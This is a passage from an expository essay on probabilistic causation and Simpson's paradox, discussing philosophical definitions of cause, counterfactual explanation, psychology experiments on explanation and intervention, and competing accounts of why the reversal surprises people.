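Pearl argues that an explanation of a specific case should also mention sufficiency. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the drug would have cured someone who went untreated and did not recover. There were 21 such women, and the drug would have cured at most six of them. So the drug may have been necessary for both of the women who recovered on it, even though it does not reliably cure women.

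### Causes that lower the chance of their effects

Philosophers tried to define causes in terms of probabilities long before these calculations existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes a definition that Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes reached independently. An event causes a later one if it raises the later one's probability and no earlier event "screens off" the connection. An earlier event screens off the connection if conditioning on it makes the two events independent. By this definition, the harmful drug causes recovery. Patients recover more often with it, and sex does not screen off the connection, because the drug still makes a difference among men and among women. The definition requires only that some difference remain, even though the drug lowers the chance of recovery in both groups.

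Cartwright avoids this by requiring a cause to raise the probability of its effect whenever the other causes are held fixed. She leaves out any cause that the treatment affects, and each combination of the remaining causes is a homogeneous background. If sex is the only other cause of recovery, the drug lowers the probability of recovery in both backgrounds, so our patient recovered despite it. This rule assumes we know the other causes, so it doesn't reduce causation to probability, but it does rule out causal claims that don't fit the probabilities.

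John Dupré objected to Cartwright's requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every background. Suppose smoking protects carriers of a rare gene against lung cancer. By Cartwright's definition, smoking would then not cause lung cancer, which hardly anyone would accept. Dupré proposed averaging the effect over backgrounds, weighted by how common each one is, as a randomized trial does. Ellery Eells replied that an average effect is "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". He would call smoking a positive cause in most people, a negative cause in carriers of the gene, and a mixed cause in the population as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree mainly about how to use the word "cause".

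But the disagreement matters for a single patient. Suppose genes determine the four types, and the drug helps as many patients as possible. Dupré's average is still 40% with the drug and 50% without, so by that measure the drug is harmful. In Eells's terms the drug is a mixed cause, and the patient may belong to a background in which it always cures. Cartwright's definition gives the right answer for this patient only if we know their background, and sex alone may not be enough to identify it.

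Other cases seem to count against any definition that requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect. Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, retells one in which a golfer slices her drive badly, but the ball bounces off a tree into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely, yet it caused this one. Hitchcock replies that a causal claim always compares the cause with some alternative, so the slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but the ball went in despite the slice compared with a clean hit.

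This works well for the golfer, who had many alternatives, but our patient had only two, taking the drug or not. Taking it lowered a man's chance of recovery from 70% to 60%, so on Hitchcock's account all 18 men recovered despite it. But as many as nine of them might have stayed ill without it. Another reply, which Weinberger calls standard in *Path-Specific Effects*, is that the drug can be a negative cause in general and still cause one recovery. That seems right, but it doesn't give us a probabilistic test for the single case.

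### Whether there is a fact to find

The three steps assume that something about each patient determines what would have happened without the drug. If recovery depends partly on pure chance, this may be false. David Lewis rejected the idea that an event either definitely would or definitely would not have happened without its cause. We could then say only that a treated man would have had a 70% chance of recovering without the drug.

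Hitchcock compares two cases. Gene and Pat pull on a rope together. Each has a 50% chance of breaking it alone, and together they have a 75% chance. If it breaks, it seems pointless to ask whose pull did it. But if two gunmen each have a 50% chance of hitting a vase, and only the first hits it, the second clearly did not cause it to shatter, even though the second shot also raised the chance from 50% to 75%. Hitchcock finds no wholly persuasive way for probabilistic theories to deal with the vase. A recovery seems more like the vase than the rope, since doctors could in principle find out what happened in the patient's body, though the trial recorded only who took the drug and who recovered.

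### Hesslow's pills

In 1976, Germund Hesslow gave an example of a cause that works in two opposite ways. Birth control pills produce a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis, a clotting disorder, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The pills may therefore lower the overall risk, or leave it unchanged, and still cause thrombosis in a particular woman. Hesslow used this example against Suppes's theory, which *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) defended.

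Cartwright and Eells disagreed over whether to hold pregnancy fixed when judging the pills. Eells and Elliott Sober argued against holding fixed anything that the cause works through. For example, if you phone me and I answer, your call made a difference, but it makes none once we hold fixed that the phone rang. Cartwright thought we should hold pregnancy fixed only for women whom the pill did not keep from becoming pregnant. To identify these women, we already need to know what the pill did to each woman.

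The drug trial has the same structure when the third variable is blood pressure, since the drug improves blood pressure but harms patients directly. In the earlier calculation, ten of the 30 treated patients with healthy blood pressure would have had it anyway, and the other 20 had it because of the drug. Following Cartwright, we hold blood pressure fixed only for the ten. For them, the drug lowered the chance of recovery from 70% to 60%. Without the drug, the other 20 would have had high blood pressure and a 30% chance of recovery, so the drug raised their chance to 60%.

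Weinberger objects that Cartwright treats the pill's two influences as if they belonged to different women, when both can operate in the same woman. He defines a path-specific effect as, roughly, how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only one path transmitted it. For each of the 20 patients, the path through blood pressure adds 40 points and the direct path subtracts 10, for a net rise of 30. A patient in this group who recovers could reasonably say both that the drug helped and that it did harm. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that philosophers can find a single causal relation in a case like this, because he doubts that there is one.

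### Separating what we know from what we explain

Suppose we have to explain the recovery to someone who already knows that the patient took the drug. In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013, first published in 1997), Chajewska and Halpern treat the explanandum, here the recovery, as one of several observations. They consider how probable it was before anyone observed it, given the other observations. An explanation must be something we are not already sure of, and it can cite only variables that come before the explanandum in the causal graph. They rate each explanation by its prior probability and its explanatory power, which is the probability of the explanandum given the explanation, divided by the probability of the explanandum before the explanation is taken into account. One explanation is better than another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher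 on one.

A patient who took the drug had a 50% chance of recovery, with a 60% chance for men and 20% for women. "Man" has an explanatory power of 1.2 and a prior of 0.75, while "woman" has an explanatory power of 0.4 and a prior of 0.25, so being a man is the better explanation. If we had to explain the treatment as well as the recovery, the power of "man" would be 1.8, mostly because men take the drug more often, which has nothing to do with why this patient recovered.

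They use two numbers because either one alone can mislead. For example, a bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 land heads nine times in ten and one lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin and tosses it, and it lands tails. The coin is about 92% likely to be one of the 99, but that hardly explains the tails. Drawing the odd coin would explain the tails well, but it was very unlikely. Neither explanation beats the other under their rule, and they concede that the rule leaves too many explanations unranked.

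A bigger problem appears when we don't know whether the patient took the drug. With equal priors, "took the drug" has an explanatory power of 1.11 and "no drug" has 0.89, so taking the harmful drug gets the higher score as an explanation. Requiring causes to come before their effects does not prevent this, because the drug comes before recovery and the score still uses ordinary conditional probabilities. We could repair the score by using the recovery rates after an intervention, which swaps the two numbers.

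### Explanation relative to what someone knows

Halpern and Pearl replace the conditional probabilities with counterfactuals. They represent what an inquirer knows by the set of contexts the inquirer still thinks possible. When the inquirer knows the causal model, a fact or combination of facts explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

- The outcome occurs in every context the inquirer thinks possible.
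- In every one of those contexts where the explanation is true, it is a cause of the outcome.
- No part of it would be enough.
- The inquirer thinks it may be true but is not certain of it.

A cause, roughly, is something without which the outcome would not have occurred, perhaps while we hold some other variables at chosen values.

Few explanations meet the second condition. In Halpern and Pearl's example, Victoria has a tan and has been on holiday to the Canary Islands. If it might have been cloudy there, and she might have used a tanning salon, the holiday is not a full explanation. They call it a partial explanation, and its "goodness" is the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she went and is tanned.

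Suppose we know that a man in the trial recovered, but not whether he took the drug. The goodness of "took the drug" is the probability of necessity, which is the share of recovered treated men who would not have recovered without the drug. It is between 0 and 0.5. The goodness of "no drug" is the share of recovered untreated men who would not have recovered on the drug, which is between 0.14 and 0.57. "No drug" has the higher goodness whichever model is true. If the drug never helps anyone, "took the drug" has a goodness of 0, however many men take it.

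Goodness and the probability of necessity can differ when the model includes more variables. Suppose the drug cures 60% of men but shuts down an immune response that would have cured 70%. Some of the 18 treated men who recovered would have recovered without the drug, so it was not necessary for them, even though it cured them. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us keep the immune response switched off while we take away the drug, and then none of the 18 recovers. The drug therefore causes all 18 recoveries, and its goodness is 1.

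The last of the four conditions is the easiest to object to. A doctor who prescribed the drug knows that the patient took it, so the drug can't be part of any explanation for that doctor, even if it cured the patient. The causal explanation tree, though, can cite known facts. People do say "Aha! That explains it" about facts they have just learned. Halpern and Pearl reply that such a fact explains the outcome relative to what the person knew before learning it. They also let an explanation include information about the causal model. Someone who knows that a friend with lung cancer worked with asbestos can learn why the friend is ill by learning that asbestos causes lung cancer. Similarly, the doctor could learn that the drug cures men with a certain gene.

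Halpern and Pearl themselves point out a risk in allowing this. If we add a variable to the model for whatever unknown factor made the difference, an outcome that had no explanation now has one. We could say the patient recovered because he is a "drug responder", without knowing anything more about him.

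## How people explain, and why the reversal surprises them

Most of the definitions of explanation described so far rest on their inventors' own judgment. Pacer and colleagues, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked other people for explanations, using the drug trial's probabilities. In one story, the patients become aliens, carrying a gene replaces being a man, a vaccine replaces the drug, and a disease replaces recovery. The vaccine cuts the risk of disease from 70% to 60% for carriers and from 30% to 20% for the rest. Participants had to explain why an alien had the disease. Other participants got the same network in a story about lakes.

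### Writing an explanation

The researchers recruited 188 people online. They dropped 18 who did not finish or follow the instructions and 61 who got a simple reading question wrong. Of the remaining 109, some worked with the trial's network and others with a circuit. Each participant wrote down the single best explanation, which could cite more than one cause. An assistant who did not know the hypotheses then recorded the causes each participant cited.

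Of the people given the trial's network, 73% blamed the gene and the lack of a vaccine together. The trial's equivalent, "man, no drug", has the highest label in the causal explanation tree. Most Relevant Explanation ranks the gene and the lack of a vaccine second, after the gene alone. By posterior probability, the pair comes seventh out of eight, because few carriers had missed the vaccine.

Pacer and colleagues then ranked all the possible explanations by how many people gave each one. They compared this ranking with each method's ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

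| Rank correlation with people's answers | Trial's network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tree's label, all explanations | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Most probable explanation | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Flores's score (posterior probability), all explanations | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Causal tree, only explanations the tree reaches | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Flores's tree, only explanations the tree reaches | 0.41 | 0.01 |

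On the trial's network, the causal method did best and the methods that rely on posterior probability did badly. But Most Relevant Explanation, an evidential method, did nearly as well as the causal one. The two methods rank the eight explanations almost identically, with two pairs of neighbours swapped and a correlation of 0.95, so this network could hardly have distinguished between them.

A simpler evidential score, the disease rate among the aliens who fit each explanation, would have come closer still. It ranks "gene, no vaccine" first, at 70%, and its order differs from the causal one only in putting "vaccine" above "no vaccine". So the experiment is good evidence that people don't choose explanations by posterior probability, but weak evidence that they think about interventions rather than observed rates.

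The story may also have helped the causal method. People expect vaccines to prevent disease, so a participant who ignored the numbers might still have blamed the missing vaccine. The published correlations combine the alien and lake cases, so it is hard to tell how much this expectation mattered.

### Two popular answers in the circuit

In the circuit, current flows if gate A is faulty, or if gate B is faulty along with C or D. One of the stories replaced the gates with four diseases and the current with a fever. The fever needs two proteins. Disease A produces both, B produces one, and C and D each produce the other. Out of 1,000 aliens, 16 have A, 100 have B, 150 have C and 100 have D.

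Participants split between "B and C" (43%) and "A" (40%). Pacer and colleagues were surprised that so many chose the pair, because it is slightly less common than A alone (15 aliens in 1,000 against 16) and cites more causes. Earlier work by Lombrozo, a co-author, had found that people may prefer an explanation with fewer causes even when it is less likely. Perhaps some participants compared the separate counts for B and C (100 and 150) with 16 and didn't multiply the two rates. But the two answers score almost equally on Most Relevant Explanation at these rates, 42.6 for A and 40.8 for the pair, so choosing the pair isn't obviously a mistake. Yuan and colleagues reported a slightly higher score for the pair in a circuit of the same design.

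Even so, no method predicted the answers well. The two best correlations were 0.22 and 0.20, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. The circuit allows 80 explanations, but two of them account for more than four-fifths of the answers, so the other 78 in each ranking are explanations that few people gave.

Part of the problem is that the causal label ranks many explanations equally. Pacer and colleagues report that 38 explanations guarantee the fever and so tie for first, although a direct count gives 37. "The alien has all four diseases" ties with "the alien has A", even though only about 24 aliens in a million have all four.

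Trees are also limited because every explanation in a tree starts with the variable at the top. No tree can offer both "A" alone and "B and C" without A, and at least 40% of participants chose whichever one it leaves out. When Pacer and colleagues counted only the explanations that the causal tree reaches, its correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.06. They add that any method that returns a single best explanation will miss this kind of disagreement among people who have the same facts.

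### Rating other people's explanations

People may fail to think of a good explanation and still recognize it when they see it. Pacer and colleagues suspected that this might have put the methods based on probability at a disadvantage, so they ran a second experiment in which 165 people rated ready-made explanations on a slider from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The six explanations for the trial's network and 13 for the circuit included every explanation that more than one person in any condition had written, plus the top two from each method.

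The researchers scored each method by comparing its ranking with each participant's. They counted how many explanations the two rankings shared in first place, then in the first two places, and so on down the list. They divided each count by the total number of explanations, added the results, and averaged the sums over participants. A random ranking would score about 2.53 on the trial's network and 4.85 on the circuit.

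| Summed score | Trial's network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tree's label | 3.00 | 5.60 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| Most probable explanation | 2.64 | 5.26 |
| Flores's score | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| Random order, no ties | 2.53 | 4.85 |
| Highest possible | 3.50 | 7.00 |

Flores's score did no better than chance on the trial's network. The causal label and Most Relevant Explanation both scored about halfway between chance and perfect, though no method could score perfectly unless all the participants agreed. The two methods' scores differed by 0.04, which is too little to favour either.

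Ties make the circuit scores harder to interpret. Only two of the 13 explanations give a value to every gate, so the most probable explanation method ranks those two and leaves the other 11 tied for eighth place. The researchers count all 11 as matches from eighth place on. A random ranking with the same ties would score 5.17, so the method's 5.26 is barely above chance. The causal label's ties all enter at sixth place, which implies 11 tied explanations and the same chance score. Most Relevant Explanation was ahead until that point, and its circuit score was 0.58 above its own chance score, compared with 0.43 for the causal label.

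### Do people separate seeing from doing?

Other experiments test more directly whether people reason about interventions. In the trial, seeing that a patient did not take the drug gives a clue to the patient's sex, but withholding the drug does not. Someone who understands interventions should treat the two cases differently.

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave 238 students at the University of Texas a problem in which event A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D has occurred. They asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. On Pearl's theory, we imagine setting B from outside, which cuts the arrow from A to B, so we should still believe that A happened. Of the students who read the problem in terms of causes, 79% said yes, compared with 36% of those who read it as "if A then B" statements.

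The students also got a story in which a prism splits a beam of light in two, and either half is enough to activate a robot. When asked whether the original beam would have shone if one half had not reached the robot, 71% said yes with causal wording and 55% with "if" wording. The gap was probably smaller because the robot story is clearly about physical causes, however it is worded.

The causal wording might simply have made people surer that the first event had happened, so in a second experiment Sloman and Lagnado told 20 students that it had. The gap remained on the abstract problem (74% against 50%) but was not significant on the robot problem (55% against 45%). The researchers suspected that some students had read "if D did not occur" as a sign that D's cause had failed too. To remove this ambiguity, the problems in a third experiment described somebody stepping in to prevent the event.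 Most students then kept their belief in the cause, 80% on the abstract problem and 75% on the robot problem.

Their cleanest result comes from a question about a rocket with two components, where A makes B operate. They divided 78 students into two groups of about equal size. One group had to suppose that B was not operating and say whether A would still operate, and 68% said yes. The other group had to suppose that something had "prevented" B from operating, and 89% said yes. Almost everyone agreed that B would stop if A did, so the students had not treated the two components as unconnected.

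These problems don't require people to learn from data. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, studied whether people can observe a system and then predict what would happen if they acted on it. In one of their models, a substance P in animals' blood raises the levels of substances H and X, and X raises the level of S. P is high half the time, and each cause always produces its effects. If we observe that H is high, P must be high, so S must be high too. If we instead raise H by injecting it, we learn nothing about P, so S still has a 50% chance of being high.

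Although participants had seen only observations, never an injection, their predictions in four experiments depended on whether they thought someone had observed an event or produced it. The predictions also varied with the structure of the model and the strength of its causes. As a control, Waldmann and Hagmayer asked about a second model, in which H affects S through a chain of other substances. In that model, the correct prediction should be the same whether H is observed to be high or is injected, so a person who simply distrusted injections would answer incorrectly.

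These findings count against theories on which people learn only which events go together. Meder, Hagmayer and Waldmann (2005) point out in *Doing After Seeing* that such theories treat learning from observation and learning from the results of one's actions as separate processes, and leave out the knowledge the two share. But the people in these experiments already knew which events caused which, and people do much worse when they have to work that out from the data. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer, Steyvers and colleagues (2003) found that learners could do this to some extent by watching and somewhat better when they could intervene, though still far from perfectly.

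### Reasoning with a third variable

To work out from the table that 40% would recover if everyone took the drug, we have to do more than cut an arrow in the causal diagram. We also have to notice that sex matters, see that the treated group is mostly men, and reweight the rates. In experiments on Simpson's paradox by Fiedler, Walther, Freytag and Nickel (2003), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally failed to take proper account of a third variable, even when there were clear signs that it was relevant. Other studies found that people do better if they have a causal model, statistical training or strong motivation.

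The reversal may surprise people partly because they overlook the sizes of the groups, and without noticing those sizes they can't see how the totals could reverse. Psychologists have studied similar neglect of base rates in other problems, but according to the encyclopedia, there is no known systematic research connecting it with Simpson's paradox.

People can fail to solve a problem without finding its answer impossible, though. For example, most people who can't do long division don't think the result is a paradox. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several explanations of why the reversal seems impossible to people.

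### Pearl: the drug would be impossible

Pearl distinguishes the reversal, a fact about fractions, from the paradox, which is people's disbelief when they see the reversal. In his view, they disbelieve it because they read the recovery rates as effects of the drug. By his causal sure-thing principle, people are right that no drug can harm both men and women but help people in general, and their mistake is to think the table describes such a drug.

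Pearl argues that the error is not just arithmetical, because arithmetical surprises wear off. Students may think that multiplying two averages gives the average of the products, but a few counterexamples correct the mistake. The reversal has fascinated statisticians and philosophers for over a century. Pearl also points out that people's choice of table changes with the story even when the numbers stay the same, as Simpson noticed with his cards and patients, so the numbers alone cannot explain their choice.

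The experiments on seeing and doing fit Pearl's account, since they show that people reason about interventions without training in the theory. Some more direct evidence comes from preliminary experiments by Miriam Schoenfield, a philosopher with a similar causal explanation. In them, cases of the paradox seemed less paradoxical to people who had learned the causal structure. It is unclear whether this favours a causal account, because anyone who learns why men took the drug more often also learns that they did, and that would help a person whose only mistake was about fractions.

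The argument from history is also weaker than it looks. Experts may have stayed interested because they had to decide which table to act on, and nearly everyone agrees that this is a causal question. Their interest doesn't show what surprises someone seeing the table for the first time.

### Bandyopadhyay: a mistake about ratios

In *Simpson's Paradox and Causality*, Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues accept that we need causal knowledge to decide what to do about a reversal, but deny that we need it to explain why the reversal is surprising. People assume that whatever holds in each part of a population must hold in the whole, but this is false for ratios.

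Their main example has no patients or treatments:

| Red marbles | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Small | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

In each bag, big marbles are more often red than small ones, but after we pour both bags into one box, small marbles are more often red. The reversal is surprising even though nobody thinks a marble's size causes its colour.

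They also surveyed 106 students. One question described a district with two high schools where girls have a higher graduation rate than boys at each school. It asked whether girls must also have the higher rate in the district as a whole. Only 12% correctly answered that there was not enough information, while 83% said yes. A second question put the same problem in algebraic symbols. This time 29% got it right and 57% said yes. The researchers report seeing the same pattern in philosophy classes over many years.

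The survey shows that the mistake is common and that people make it even with bare symbols, which is hard for Pearl to explain. But more people made it with the story than without. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that students who were afraid of mathematics might have picked "not enough information" as an easy way out. Students may also have assumed that each school had about as many girls as boys, as most schools do. In that case girls would have the higher rate in the district, and some of the 83% made a reasonable assumption rather than a mistake about ratios.

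The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that demonstrating a mistake does not explain it. A full explanation would identify a correct way of reasoning that people misapply. One candidate is reasoning about totals. If more girls than boys graduate from each school, then more girls than boys graduate in the district, and people could easily assume the same is true of graduation rates. The survey did not test this.

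The marble example may involve causal ideas after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson’s Paradox* points out that sorting objects into containers before drawing from one can be equivalent to an intervention. As in the earlier example with two bags, the reversal disappears if a coin toss chooses the bag. A big marble is then red 62% of the time and a small one 45%, so the intuitive answer is correct. People who picture themselves reaching into a bag may be answering this question instead of the one about the box. That would make their answers consistent with Pearl's account, but it is a guess about what they picture, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues ask about proportions without mentioning drawing anything.

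Another objection was that people always look for a causal story, so they would want to know, for instance, whether blue marbles are more brittle. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply, rightly it seems, that a causal story would explain how the marbles came to be in those proportions, but not why the proportions are surprising.

### Fitelson: two readings of one sentence

Fitelson, in *Confirmation, Causation, and Simpson’s Paradox*, also explains the surprise without causes, but traces it to an ambiguity in how we describe evidence. Compare two sentences about the trial:

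- If a patient is a man, taking the drug lowers his chance of recovery.
- Being a man who took the drug lowers a patient's chance of recovery.

The first sentence, which Fitelson calls suppositional, compares treated men with men in general (60% against 62.5%) and is true. The second, which he calls conjunctive, compares treated men with all patients (60% against 45%) and is false. For women, both kinds of sentence are true, since 20% of treated women recovered, compared with 27.5% of all women and 45% of all patients.

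If the conjunctive sentence were true of both sexes, there could be no reversal. Treated men and treated women would both have recovery rates below 45%. The rate for all treated patients is an average of the two, so it would also be below 45%, but it is 50%. Fitelson proves that this holds for any such case. He suggests that people mistake the first kind of sentence for the second and so think they have been told a contradiction.

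People may confuse the two kinds of sentence because "support" has two meanings. Evidence can "support" a conclusion in the sense that the conclusion is very probable given the evidence, or in the sense that the evidence makes it more probable than before. One can be true without the other. After a positive test for a rare disease, a patient may still be very probably healthy, although the test has made that less probable. If "support" means only that the probability is high, the two kinds of sentence are equivalent and a reversal is impossible. Fitelson notes that people seem to mix up these two meanings in other well-known reasoning errors.

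The reversal also looks like a failure of ordinary logic. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "if it doesn't rain, the match is off", we can conclude that the match is off. Fitelson credits Kotzen with observing that the same pattern can fail for statements about evidence. Taking the drug is evidence against recovery if we know the patient is a man, and also if we know the patient is a woman, but not if the patient's sex is unknown.

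Fitelson's account has the advantage of covering every reversal, including the marbles. He also objects that Pearl has to assume the treatment has no influence on the third variable, which descriptions of the paradox don't state. But Fitelson reports no experiments of his own on the confusion he describes. That confusion is also easier to imagine in someone who hears a sentence than in someone who reads a table. The trial's table puts 60% for treated men next to 70% for untreated men, so readers can see which groups to compare, yet the totals still surprise them.

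### How to test the explanations

It is hard to design an experiment that separates these accounts, because the causal and numerical conditions for a reversal usually occur together. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, sex has no effect on who gets it, and about the same proportion of men and women take it. A person who expects no reversal in such a trial could be thinking about causes or about proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments are unlikely to settle the question soon, because people find these problems so difficult.

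The blood pressure version of the trial offers one way to test these explanations. It has the same counts as the version with sex, but the drug really does raise recovery overall. If Pearl is right, people who understand this should find the blood pressure table less surprising. If the surprise comes from ratios or from an ambiguous sentence, the two tables should be about equally surprising, because the ratios and sentences are the same in both.

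Fitelson proposes looking at cases where the treatment influences the third variable but people still sense a paradox. He says that Pearl's explanation doesn't apply to such cases, while his own does. The test would be fair only if the influence were large. In the blood pressure version, the drug directly lowers recovery by 10 points and healthy blood pressure raises it by 40, so the drug must make healthy blood pressure more than 25 points more common to help overall. If it made healthy blood pressure only one point more common, it would still lower recovery by 9.6 points. Someone who thought the table showed such a drug helping patients overall would be right to find that impossible, so Pearl could still explain the surprise.
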